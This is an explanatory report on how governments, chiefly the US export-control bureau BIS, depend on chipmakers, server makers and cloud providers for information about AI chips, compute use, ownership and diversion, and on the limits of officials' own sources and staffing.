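# Governments' dependence on chipmakers and cloud providers for compute information

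## AI chips, data centers and the information governments want

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Analysts measure it in chips, chip-hours or FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Nearly all the compute behind large AI systems comes from AI chips, processors built for AI work and also called GPUs or accelerators. Nvidia, a Californian company, supplies the largest share of them, including the H100, the H200 and the newer Blackwell series. The chips run in data centers, buildings that power and cool thousands of them, and many users rent them over the internet from cloud companies.

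The United States restricts exports of AI chips, several countries subsidize access to them, and power-grid planners have to estimate how much electricity new data centers will use. Officials need information from private companies to do this work, and they get most of it by asking the companies or requiring them to report it.

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explained why compute appeals to policymakers more than the other ingredients of AI. Large AI projects need so many chips and so much electricity that they are hard to hide. Sellers can withhold physical chips, whereas anybody can copy a dataset or an algorithm. Few companies make the chips, and computing power "can be easily measured, reported, and verified." That is true when a cluster's operator cooperates, but a government may still lack the measurements because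 somebody else usually collects them.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of 500 systems from 2019 to 2025, found that companies' share of total AI supercomputer performance grew rapidly while the share held by governments and universities shrank. A government can check its own inventory for information about a machine it owns, but it has to ask the AI developer xAI about Colossus, the largest system in the study, which had 200,000 chips in March 2025.

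### One chip, from design to rental

Nvidia designs its Blackwell chips but owns no factory, so it orders them from a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. For most Nvidia processors the foundry is Taiwan's TSMC, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google*. A packager then mounts the processor together with stacks of fast memory, which Nvidia gets mainly from SK Hynix of South Korea. Some packagers are specialist firms, but the OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*, a survey written for competition authorities, describes TSMC and other foundries as doing more of this work themselves for advanced chips. Nvidia is the only possible seller at every step, because TSMC makes the chip to Nvidia's order and cannot offer it to anyone else. The finished product stays in Nvidia's stock until Nvidia sells it.

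Server makers such as Dell, Foxconn or Supermicro are often the first buyers of AI chips. They build the chips into servers and sell the servers, sometimes through a distributor. This complicates the public estimates in *AI Chip Owners*, from the research group Epoch AI. Nvidia records revenue when it delivers to the immediate customer, so a chip can count as sold well before its final owner receives it. The data center then takes weeks or months more to switch it on.

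The final owner is usually a hyperscaler (one of the largest cloud and internet companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google) or a neocloud, a smaller company that mainly rents out AI chips. The servers may be in a building owned by a colocation operator, a third party that rents out space, power and cooling but has no claim on the chips. Ownership can be unclear. Outside investors or the data-center developer hold stakes in some of xAI's sites through joint ventures, and will do so at Meta's planned Hyperion site. Companies also pledge clusters as collateral for loans. Epoch AI assigns ownership informally for these reasons and warns against using its figures for financial analysis.

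AI developers may rent chips instead of owning them. OpenAI rents most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and the neocloud CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google. Microsoft also rents some capacity from neoclouds and then rents it to its own customers. Meta, one of the largest chip owners, also rents from Google and CoreWeave. A chip may therefore sit in one company's building, belong to a second and be used by a customer of a third.

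Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, with the chip company Broadcom. It installs most of them in its own data centers, where it either uses them or rents them out. It has also begun selling TPU systems to other operators, as TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) noted. When Google keeps a chip, there is no sale to a final customer, so outsiders lack the sales record they rely on for Nvidia's chips.

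### Export controls and the Bureau of Industry and Security

Export controls require sellers to get a government license before sending certain goods to certain countries or buyers. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these rules for commercial goods that also have military uses. Since October 2022, it has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. It rates chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. BIS can grant a license, refuse it or attach conditions, and it can penalize companies that break the rules. It also sends officials on end-use checks, which are visits to confirm that exported goods are in the right place and with the right user. It most wants to catch diversion,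 the movement of a controlled chip to a place or user BIS did not authorize.

The H200 decision of January 2026 shows how much this work depends on company information. BIS moved license applications for sales of that chip to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, subject to conditions. Tang and Tran (2026) describe these in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. Applicants must certify that total shipments to China will stay within 50% of equivalent shipments to US users, identify and document downstream users, and disclose who will use the chips remotely. Each condition depends on information that BIS does not generate itself. The 50% cap, for instance, requires a count of shipments to American users, which would most obviously come from the seller's records. Tang and Tran doubt that officials can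 audit the conditions once the chips are in China, where buyers can redirect them and shell companies can hide who benefits.

Export licenses cover shipments of chips, but a customer abroad can rent a chip without importing it. The US remote-access rule of November 2026 concerns this gap.

### What officials ask

Officials in export control, AI safety, industrial policy and energy planning have different goals, but they ask overlapping questions about how many chips exist, where they are, who owns them, who rents them, what they are used for, and how much electricity they use. What independent researchers can find out gives a fair idea of how much a government could learn without the companies' help.

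Chipmakers do not publish exact sales for most models and periods, so researchers estimate the number of chips from revenue. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales starts with Nvidia's data-center revenue, takes the 80 to 85% that comes from computing products rather than networking, and uses reported prices to convert that revenue into chips. To add up different models, Epoch AI converts them to H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of an Nvidia H100. The unit is rough because real performance depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculated that about 16 million of these were in use at that date if chips take one quarter to go from delivery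 to use, and about 12 million if they take two.

It is harder to determine where AI compute is located than who owns it. Epoch AI's ownership figures do not break compute down by country, and a company based in one country may build data centers in another. By September 2026, Epoch AI's separate public tracker, *AI data centers*, covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global AI compute.

Public estimates of who owns AI compute are better. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, and that all Chinese companies together owned just over 5%. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, the two quantities an export-control official would most want to know. Epoch AI cites an estimate by the researchers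 Grunewald and Fist that more than 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s were smuggled in 2024, with wide uncertainty. It adds that smuggling on this scale could not bring China near the American hyperscalers, which own millions of chips. That seems right, but it is less reassuring to an agency that has to stop particular chips from reaching particular users.

Outsiders mostly have to guess who rents AI chips and for what purpose. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used perhaps 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, depending on how many chips were running. Hyperscalers divide their chips among cloud customers, in-house AI laboratories and products such as search and advertising, and Epoch AI calls the relative ranking of these uses "quite unclear." A safety official therefore cannot tell from ownership data whether a given cluster is training a new model or choosing advertisements.

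Grid planners need data on electricity use, which can also help check the other answers. Colossus needed 300 megawatts for its 200,000 chips in March 2025, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. Epoch AI estimates that a data center draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, because servers, networks and cooling also use power. Researchers can use ratios like these to convert a power figure into a chip count. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* converts OpenAI's annual power figures into computing capacity, based on the mix of Nvidia chips on sale over time. The conversion fails if the power figure is wrong or if nobody outside the company has one.

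### Withheld, wrong or unknown

Economists use the term "information asymmetry" when one party to a decision knows much more than the other. The standard example is a used-car sale, where only the seller knows the car's faults. The term fits much of the relationship between chip companies and governments, but people use it loosely for three problems that have different remedies: a company doesn't share what it knows, a company provides inaccurate information, or nobody has the information.

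The simplest problem is that companies don't publish the information. Nvidia used to publish the share of its revenue billed to customers with Singapore addresses, which rose from 8% to 22% in the years after US export controls took effect. It stopped in July 2025, according to a JPMorgan report summarized in NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces A New Challenge*, though it presumably still has the figure. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership notes that buyers rarely disclose their Nvidia purchases, and that hyperscalers publish their total capital spending without showing how much of it goes to AI chips. A government with the legal power to demand such figures can solve this problem by using that power.

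Inaccurate information is more troublesome, because a legal demand may produce more of it. Information can also mislead without anyone lying. Tang and Tran describe reports of users linked to China who reached American chips through intermediaries that hid their identities. A cloud company in that position would truthfully report the name on the contract, which would mislead officials. Accurate figures can also mislead when a definition changes. Through most of 2025 Nvidia said that "large cloud service providers" made up about half of its data-center revenue, and for the quarter ending January 2026 it said that "hyperscalers" made up slightly over half. Epoch AI found that the earlier label covered four companies and the later one added Meta, so the original four companies' share had fallen even though the reported figures were nearly equal. Officials need a second source to check such information,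 such as an inspection, a customs record or a power bill.

Nobody has some of the information governments want. If a developer splits one large training job across ten clusters, rented from different providers under different names, each provider sees a modest customer and none knows the total. Members of Tang and Tran's working group thought that, to catch such a job, officials might have to set reporting thresholds at a tenth of the size of run they care about. Somebody would then have to match usage patterns, payments and identities across accounts, many of which belong to universities and start-ups doing nothing wrong. A reporting duty alone does not help, because companies would have nothing to report until someone had built a way to measure these split jobs.

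The distinction between information that companies keep secret and information that nobody has is less clear in practice. One example is how much American compute Chinese companies rent in Southeast Asia. Cloud companies there know their customer lists and mostly keep them private, but some of the listed customers may be fronts, and nobody has combined the lists. An official who assumes the companies are only keeping the answer secret will demand the lists and then overestimate what they contain.

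### How few companies hold the answers

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia accounted for 62.5% of the AI computing power that the major chipmakers shipped between April and June 2026, and Google for 25.4%, Hindustan Times reported. Other figures for Nvidia's share differ mostly because they count different things. The OECD's figure of over 80% covers only GPUs, which leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Marketplace's *Nvidia's leadership shakeup could cost the company's chip dominance* (2026) gives 70 to 90% of the chips used for AI and adds that the share has been slipping. JPMorgan's figure is only 39%, down from more than 80% in 2023–2025, but it covers agreements for future computing with leading AI developers. The 62.5% estimate is the most useful for an official asking how much new compute one company could account for, but Epoch AI derives its Nvidia estimates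 largely from Nvidia's own revenue statements, so they are less independent of the company than they may appear.

The cloud market is also concentrated. Amazon Web Services had 26% of it in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft Azure 19% and Google Cloud 16%, according to Synergy Research Group figures published by TelecomTV. These shares, which total 61%, are for all cloud infrastructure services, of which AI-specific services make up about a third. Chip manufacturing, further up the supply chain, is even more concentrated. TSMC's leadership claimed in 2024 that 99% of the world's AI accelerators used its technologies.

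The concentration of computing power among a few companies is convenient for a government short of staff. Full records from Nvidia and Google would cover nearly nine-tenths of the computing power that the major chipmakers shipped in the spring of 2026, and five hyperscalers could describe most of the installed stock. Officials concerned mainly with the largest training runs also have few companies to ask, because the leading developers rent from a handful of well-known clouds.

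The same fact makes the companies risky sources. If Nvidia's count is wrong, no other company has a comparable one to check it against, and if Nvidia stops publishing a number, as it did with Singapore, that number is no longer available. Nvidia also has a large stake in what officials conclude. Its data-center business took in $89 billion in the three months to July 2026, and a finding that chips are leaking through a country could reduce its sales there. This doesn't show that Nvidia's figures are false, but it is a reason to want a check on them.

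The concentration of AI compute in a few companies is also least useful to export officials for tracking the buyers they worry about most. The 29% of AI compute outside the five hyperscalers is spread over neoclouds, AI developers, Chinese companies and a large remainder that Epoch AI can only label "Other." Nvidia often sells to such buyers through server makers and distributors, so it may know little about them. A government with excellent relations with Amazon, Google and Microsoft could still never hear of a small cloud company in that remainder, such as one in a third country that rents to a customer with a hidden owner.

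## What each company can see, and what officials can see without them

A company in the chip supply chain learns what it needs to fill orders, bill customers and keep machines running, and rarely has a reason to learn more. The history of a single AI chip is therefore split among five or six firms, most of which lose track of the chip soon after they pass it on.

### From the foundry to the server maker

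TSMC knows how many wafers (the silicon discs from which it cuts chips) it has processed for Nvidia and which design it printed on each. The H100's processor measures 814 square millimeters, so a standard 300-millimeter wafer has room for about 60 of them, and the factory's tests show how many work. Officials could use those records to test a claim about Nvidia's total output but not one about its sales, because TSMC plays no part in those. TSMC also knows only which company placed the order. If a little-known design firm ordered chips on behalf of a restricted company, the paperwork would list only the design firm. To detect this, TSMC would have to notice something suspicious in the design.

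Nvidia can see more than any other hardware company. Its records cover orders, prices and shipments, and its products carry serial numbers, so it can look up the first buyer of a chip that turns up in the wrong place. It also learns a good deal about its largest customers' data centers by negotiating supply with them directly and giving them technical support. When it sells chips through server makers and distributors, the last address in its records may be an assembly plant, and later owners may not tell Nvidia when they move or resell a machine. Nvidia can ask its partners for the final site, or ask owners to run software that estimates a chip's location, but both methods require their cooperation.

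A server maker fills part of that gap. It records which chips it put in each server, ships the server to a named address and often sends technicians to install and repair it. For a direct sale, it may know the building and even the row of cabinets. When it sells through a distributor, it ships to a warehouse and loses this advantage. A dishonest buyer can also accept delivery at a genuine data center and move the servers afterward. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026), the head of BIS, told a House committee about the indictment of three people over an alleged multi-billion-dollar scheme to divert servers with advanced chips through Southeast Asia. In a case like that, a server maker's records would show where the servers went first.

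### The building and the cloud

A colocation operator knows which company leases each room, how much power that tenant has reserved and how much it uses, who enters the building and what arrives at the loading dock. It can guess whether a tenant is running AI chips from the power and cooling the tenant orders, and it can roughly estimate the number of chips from power readings. But the operator normally cannot log in to the tenant's servers. If the tenant is a neocloud, the operator has no list of the neocloud's customers.

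Cloud companies are closer to the user than chipmakers are. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) draws on published privacy policies and six interviews with commercial providers to work out what these companies record. It uses "compute provider" for hyperscalers, neoclouds and companies that run large data centers for their own use. The table follows the paper's account.

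| Type of data | Examples | Does the provider normally have it? | Can a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | Name, billing address, payment card, internet address | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing records | Type and number of machines, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Measurements of the whole cluster | Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, by reshaping the job, probably at a cost in speed |
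| Measurements inside each machine | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some providers | Partly, at a similar cost |
| Content | Code, training data, model settings | No | The provider does not see it |

Providers collect most of this for billing, maintenance and fraud detection, so a government would not need them to install much that is new. Customer identity is the weakest entry and the one export officials care about most. For customers who want very large clusters, Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing the "enhanced due diligence" that banks apply to risky clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on a client's ultimate owner. That seems feasible, since few customers rent at that scale, but it would not catch a job split among several names.

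How much a provider can see also depends on the kind of rental. Some customers rent part of a machine and run their jobs on software that the provider manages, so the provider can measure their activity. Others rent whole machines and install their own operating system, and the provider may then have to rely on power use, network traffic and billing records. Resale further limits what the provider can see. When Microsoft rents capacity from a neocloud and rents it to its own customers, the neocloud's contract is with Microsoft, and it is up to Microsoft to know who is using the chips.

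Heim and colleagues built a proposal for regulation on these records. They want governments to treat compute providers as regulatory intermediaries, private bodies through which a government observes or controls the firms it regulates. Governments already use banks in this way against money laundering, and they require airlines to check passengers. The proposal has four roles for providers:

- As securers, they protect AI models and training data from theft.
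- As record keepers, they store information on customers and their usage, which investigators can consult after an incident.
- As verifiers, they check who the customer is and whether a job matches the customer's description of it.
- As enforcers, they slow, limit or cut off a customer who breaks the rules.

Reporting to the government is a separate duty in this scheme. The provider would often keep its records and hand them over only when an existing law required it, but regulators might demand automatic reports of very large training runs.

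The paper rated record keeping as highly feasible, because providers already do it, and gave closing accounts the same rating. In its assessment, providers could probably verify identities and recognize large training jobs, but could not confirm which data a customer had trained on, at least not without looking at the customer's code or data. It also concluded that good providers protect careful customers against opportunistic thieves but almost certainly not against state-backed hackers.

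A provider that polices its customers may lose them to a competitor that doesn't. Heim and colleagues accept this and say their scheme depends on several countries adopting it. Another problem is that companies such as Meta and Google own much of the compute they use, so no independent provider stands between them and the government. The proposal would apply the same rules to internal use, so that a company could not escape them by claiming to have no customers. But the company would still be checking itself, and the unreliability of self-reporting is one of the main reasons Heim and colleagues give for involving compute providers.

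### Ten thousand chips for sixty days

Billing records are the most trustworthy data a cloud provider has, and an example shows how far an official can get with them. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 60 days. Each chip can perform at most about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format that developers commonly use for training. Sixty days is about 5.2 million seconds. The most the customer can have used is therefore:

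10,000 chips × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second × 5.18 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 5.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Heim and colleagues call a figure like this a theoretical compute budget. Customers use much less than this in practice, because chips sit idle between jobs and while waiting for data or for each other. Utilization is the share of the budget that a customer uses. At 10% utilization the customer has used 0.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and at 50%, 2.6 × 10²⁵.

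The range matters because it spans a legal threshold. Under the EU's AI Act, officials presume that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it, and the developer then takes on extra duties. The customer in the example crosses that threshold at a utilization of about 19.5%. The provider's bill lists machines and hours but not utilization, so nobody can tell from it whether the customer crossed the threshold.

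Assuming a typical utilization would reduce the doubt but not remove it. Heim and colleagues assumed 34% for a large training run, which would put the customer at 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well over the line. But such conversions are easy to get wrong, as their own example shows. They wrote that a developer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the reporting threshold in a 2023 US executive order. At the peak rate used above, that many chips would perform 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and about 38,000 would be enough to reach the threshold.

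The customer may also have trained more than one model. If it divided the chips equally between two models at 34% utilization, each used about 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and both stayed under the threshold. The number format matters too, since an H100 can do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Officials who ask for utilization can also be misled, because Nvidia's standard metric of that name is the share of time the chip was doing any work, which can stay near 100% while the chip runs at a third of its peak operations per second.

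To narrow the range, a provider would have to measure activity as well as access. Heim and colleagues list several ways to do this. Counters in the chip record how many instructions it executes. Traffic between the chip and its memory roughly indicates how many calculations it is doing, and traffic between machines shows which of them are working on the same job. Power draw also helps, although it is not proportional to the number of operations. Even a good measurement gives only an upper limit on the compute used for any one model, because some of the operations may have been for other work.

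The developer's training logs are the most direct evidence, and the cloud bill is useful for checking them. If the developer claimed to have used only 0.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that would be 8% of the work possible in 14.4 million chip-hours, which would cost nearly $29 million at an assumed price of $2 each. A badly run project could be that inefficient, but an official would have good reason to ask for the logs.

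A customer can split a training job among several providers at once, or train for a while with one provider and then move the half-finished model to another. Twenty days on 10,000 H100s at 34% utilization comes to 0.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so two providers could each host a stage below the 10²⁵ threshold while the total passed it. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record the rate of computation as well as the total. At 34% utilization, a customer with access to 10,000 H100s could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 34 days, and a provider can see on the first day of the contract that the customer has this capacity.

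### What encryption hides and what still shows

Cloud companies usually encrypt customers' data in storage and on the network, but processors ordinarily work on unencrypted data, which someone who controls the machine could in principle read. Providers promise in their contracts not to do this without permission unless the law requires it or it is necessary to keep the system working properly.

Confidential computing enforces much of that promise through technology. The processor sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, which the provider's software cannot read. The customer first asks for proof that the area is genuine. The hardware takes a digital fingerprint of the loaded software and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The customer checks the signature and only then releases the key that unlocks its code and data. Nvidia's H100 has this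 feature, as do recent data-center processors from AMD and Intel.

A provider that hosts an encrypted job still has its billing records, knows which machines are running and can measure their total power and network traffic. It cannot inspect the job, even under a court order, and it may lose some measurements as well. In the H100's full confidential mode, Nvidia switches off the chip's performance counters so that nobody can use them to work out what the customer is doing. Those counters are among the best tools for settling the 10,000-chip example.

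The same hardware could also help a regulator. Heim and colleagues describe how a customer might use it to prove one fact about a job, such as that the job included a particular safety test, without revealing the rest. They cautioned in 2024 that nobody had fully validated this in commercial use. This method would also shift the government's dependence to a different company, because an official who accepts a signature from an Nvidia chip is trusting Nvidia's keys and engineering.

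Even when officials cannot see the content of a computing job, they would like to know what type of job it is. Heim and colleagues call identifying the type of job workload classification, and the main categories are training a model, refining it, and inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' requests. In 2024 they expected a large training run to stand out because it would keep tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular patterns of traffic between machines and little traffic to the outside. They proposed that providers collect examples of known jobs on each type of cluster, train a classifier on them, ask large customers to declare what they are running, and investigate when the declaration and the classifier disagree.

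Experiments since then suggest that the basic idea works on a small scale. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips routinely produce, including power draw, temperature and memory use. None of these readings exposes the customer's code or data. Their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy across nine chip models. They also disguised training jobs, for example by mixing them with inference, and tested the classifier on disguises it had not been trained on. On the hardest of these, its accuracy was between 43% and 87%.

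Despite the 98.2% figure, the classifier wrongly labeled about 3% of other jobs as training, so a provider that checked 1,000 non-training jobs could expect about 30 false alarms. Heim and colleagues had already warned that a 5% error rate might be too high for reporting customers to a regulator. A provider could still reasonably use such a tool to decide which customers to question.

The readings are also only as trustworthy as whoever controls the machine. A cloud customer cannot easily alter what the provider measures, but a company that runs its own data center can replay old readings or invent new ones. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tried to get around this by clamping a sensor to the power cable of one Nvidia H200. They distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy from five-second recordings.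 Jobs using the most difficult disguise escaped a strengthened detector 12% to 52% of the time. After they added a rule that looks for the brief dip in power during a model update, the detector caught at least 98% of the disguised jobs.

An inspector could own such a sensor, so this is one of the few proposals that would let a government measure AI work for itself. The inspector would still need to get into the building, attach the sensor and make sure nobody tampered with it. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) instead explores using the timing of calculations and memory access to detect whether a chip is busy, even when neither the machine nor the manufacturer's counters can be trusted.

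These studies were done at a much smaller scale than a cluster of 10,000 chips. Gargiulo and Kulp tested a single chip, and Rahman and Tajdari's largest jobs ran on eight. Training methods are changing too. In reinforcement learning, a developer has the model produce many answers and then adjusts it according to how good they are. Producing the answers is inference, so a classifier that looks for steady training across a whole cluster could miss much of the work.

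### What officials learn for themselves

Governments also have their own sources: customs records, license applications, inspections, company registers and intelligence. Companies fill in many of the forms, but under threat of legal penalty and for purposes other than AI policy.

In the United States, exporters file electronic declarations for most sizable commercial shipments, listing the goods, their value, the destination and the recipient. Officials can search these for odd patterns, such as a sudden rise in sales to a small country. However, customs codes group AI chips and servers with other electronics, so officials can't reliably tell from the declarations how many chips of a given model have left the country. Many AI servers never enter the United States. A manufacturer can build processors from Taiwan into servers elsewhere in Asia and deliver them to a buyer in Malaysia. US export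 rules can still apply, because BIS extends them to some foreign-made products that rely on American technology, but American customs officers have no declaration for the shipment, so BIS would have to ask Taiwan or Malaysia for theirs.

License applications are more detailed. An applicant names the buyer, the end user and the intended use, and for the H200 it must add the certifications that BIS introduced in January 2026. Officials can compare applications and deny those that look wrong, but they learn nothing this way from smugglers, who do not apply.

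The most detailed public account of how BIS handles this information is the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024). The subcommittee's majority staff wrote it after a 15-month inquiry into why chips from AMD, Intel, Texas Instruments and Analog Devices kept turning up in Russian weapons. The inquiry did not examine Nvidia, but BIS relies on many of the same officers and databases to enforce the AI chip rules. The subcommittee staff found that BIS's licensing workload had doubled from about 20,000 licenses a year in 2012 to more than 40,000 in 2023. BIS staff could not review every application in detail, so they used a watch list to choose which ones to examine closely.

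End-use checks give officials their only routine direct view of exported goods. The officer tries to locate the goods and confirm that the buyer is a real business. BIS then records the check as "favorable" if the officer found no violation, "unfavorable" if the officer found a violation or false information from the company, or "unverified" if BIS could not tell, perhaps because it could not find the company. About a quarter of checks end as unfavorable or unverified. BIS does not choose its visits at random, so this share is not an estimate of how many exports are diverted.

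Most countries have no resident American officer. BIS sends pairs of agents to some of them on short trips, usually to make 25 to 30 checks in a week. At five or six checks a day, the agents can confirm that a company exists and has the goods, but they probably can't match the serial numbers of several thousand servers. BIS told the subcommittee that it could visit countries outside its officers' regions only every two or three years. In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, it made 1,304 checks on possible diversion to Russia, including five in Armenia and none in Georgia. Combined exports from the four chip companies to those two countries had nearly doubled between 2021 and 2022, and exports to Armenia in 2023 were almost 12 times their 2021 level.

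An officer can confirm that every server in an AI data center is in place without learning who logs in from abroad. BIS has visited cloud companies, including Megaspeed of Singapore, but its inspectors still need a company's customer list to find out who is renting the chips.

Company registers can help officials check the names on such a list, since they usually show a firm's directors and registered address, and often its shareholders. They are much less useful when the named shareholder holds the shares for somebody else, or when the owner is another company in a country that does not publish ownership. Searching them also takes time, skill and often knowledge of other languages. A former BIS official told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the bureau had one employee proficient in Mandarin while the official worked there.

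Intelligence agencies can sometimes learn things that no register or invoice contains, such as who is really behind a purchase. Congress has also given BIS the power to issue subpoenas, inspect companies' books, run undercover operations and make arrests. These methods are better suited to investigating a particular suspect than to counting chips or estimating how much compute a country's companies rent, and officials may be unable to use secret evidence openly against a company. Senate staff confirmed in 2024 that BIS's computer systems still made it hard for other agencies to share information with it, a problem that outside researchers had reported two years earlier.

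### How much BIS can do with what it has

Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that BIS had 299 enforcement positions and 25 enforcement officials stationed overseas. The latest count for the whole bureau, by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), was 585 funded positions in fiscal year 2024, up from 403 in 2013. Funded positions can be vacant, so fewer people may be at work.

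The overseas force has grown quickly from a very small base. Senate staff counted 11 export control officers in nine countries in 2024, and Axios (2025) reported 12 in June 2025, when BIS wanted 30. The Heritage Foundation wrote in *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge*, an undated article that probably predates the latest increase, that one officer was responsible for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Domestic offices are small too. A former senior BIS agent quoted by Export Compliance Daily (2025) said most field offices had about 10 to 12 agents.

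Kessler asked Congress to fund 669 enforcement positions and 65 overseas officials in fiscal year 2027 and to raise the enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. He said his staff had more cases and leads than they could handle. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported that the full request was $450 million and 1,077 positions, including 290 more agents and 57 people to generate leads and prosecute cases. GAO found in 2025 that BIS estimated its staffing needs one year at a time and had no long-term workforce plan, which makes it hard to judge whether the request is the right size.

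BIS also has outdated data systems, which more agents alone would not fix. When Senate staff inspected the systems in August 2024, the core of them dated from 2006. A licensing officer who searched for a company under "Inc." could miss the same company filed under "Incorporated," and analysts combined partial results by hand in spreadsheets. BIS staff had earlier estimated that they spent about 80% of their time looking for data and 20% analyzing it. BIS estimated that modernizing would cost $100 million, or $25 million a year for four years. With its current tools, BIS would struggle to match customers' names across several cloud providers even if it had every provider's customer list.

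BIS also relied heavily on companies to police themselves. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that BIS did not require chip companies' export compliance programs to include any particular element or undergo outside review. BIS published guidelines and offered to review a company's program on request. From fiscal year 2022 to May 2024, it reviewed four programs at semiconductor-related companies. None of the four manufacturers the subcommittee examined had a program that fully met BIS's recommended practices, and BIS had not reviewed any of their programs since Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

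BIS officials, who did not blame a lack of legal power, told the subcommittee that voluntary cooperation worked better than a single rule, partly because manufacturers and distributors run such different businesses. That argument has some merit, since a company that expects punishment may volunteer less. BIS has since become much more willing to punish, and by Kessler's figures its penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. Larger fines give companies a stronger reason to look for violations, but BIS still has to find out about a violation before it can fine anyone.

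During its inquiry, the subcommittee encountered another drawback of relying on goodwill. BIS warned that if Senate staff obtained certain records of BIS's dealings with the four chip companies, the companies might become less willing to cooperate with the agency. The subcommittee objected and refused to narrow its requests.

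## Information that companies share by choice

Chip and cloud companies give governments a good deal of information that no law requires. Executives and engineers brief officials in private, usually without leaving a public record. Industry members of BIS's technical advisory committees discuss where to set export-control limits, partly in closed meetings. Companies publish statements about their compliance programs or about particular accusations, as Nvidia has done about chip diversion. A company that discovers its own violation can report it to BIS in the hope of a smaller penalty. Agencies can also send companies voluntary questionnaires, as US energy officials did in their 2026 pilot surveys of data-center electricity use.

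A well-documented example is the questionnaire that the US Commerce Department sent to chipmakers and their customers in September 2021. It concerned a worldwide shortage of all kinds of chips, not just AI chips. But the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ran it, and TSMC was one of the main respondents. BIS wanted to know who was buying which chips and how many they had in stock, which is close to what export officials now want to know about AI chips.

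### The Commerce Department's request of September 2021

A chip shortage had idled car factories, and the US Commerce Department could not find out where the chips were going. Leonard (2021) reported in *White House weighs invoking defense law to get chip data* that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had heard suppliers accuse customers of buying two or three times what they needed, while customers complained that suppliers would not give them straight answers. Her staff had met with the industry for months, but many companies refused to hand over business data.

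BIS therefore wrote a voluntary questionnaire, which still needed clearance from the White House budget office under the Paperwork Reduction Act. Borman (2021) requested that clearance for BIS on September 9 in *Emergency Approval request letter for OMB*. In its paperwork notice, *Risks in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021), BIS estimated that 100 companies would each spend four hours responding. It published the questions on September 24 and set a deadline of November 8.

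BIS's *Request for Public Comments on Risks in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021) contained 13 questions for sellers and 13 for buyers. BIS asked sellers to name the top three customers for their products with the longest order backlogs and estimate each customer's share of sales. It also asked how many days of stock they held, how long customers waited for delivery, and how they divided up chips when they could not fill every order. It asked buyers to estimate how many chips they would buy in the next six months if there were no shortage, and how many they actually expected to get. Companies could mark pages as confidential if they also filed a public version.

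Raimondo warned that she might make the answers compulsory under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War-era law that gives the president broad authority to direct industry in a crisis. If companies did not comply, she told Leonard, "they'll leave me no choice." Leonard noted that it was unclear how she would use the law to obtain information, but ETNews' *Consider the scope of submissions from overseas companies such as TSMC* mentioned a precedent from 2011, when the government used it to investigate foreign-made software and hardware.

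SupplyChainBrain reported in *Top Global Chipmakers Resist Biden Bid for Supply Chain Data* (2021) that executives and lawmakers in Taiwan and South Korea objected to the Biden administration's request. Chipmakers' contracts commonly forbid them to reveal anything about their customers, and a breach can bring large penalties or end the relationship. A few days before the deadline, the US Commerce Department agreed to accept figures by industry, such as cars, phones and computers, instead of customer names, according to Kim Heung-soon in *‘Client List Can Be Omitted’... US Eases Semiconductor Information Submission Pressure*. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo also phoned the chief executives of the major chipmakers, and all of them promised to comply.

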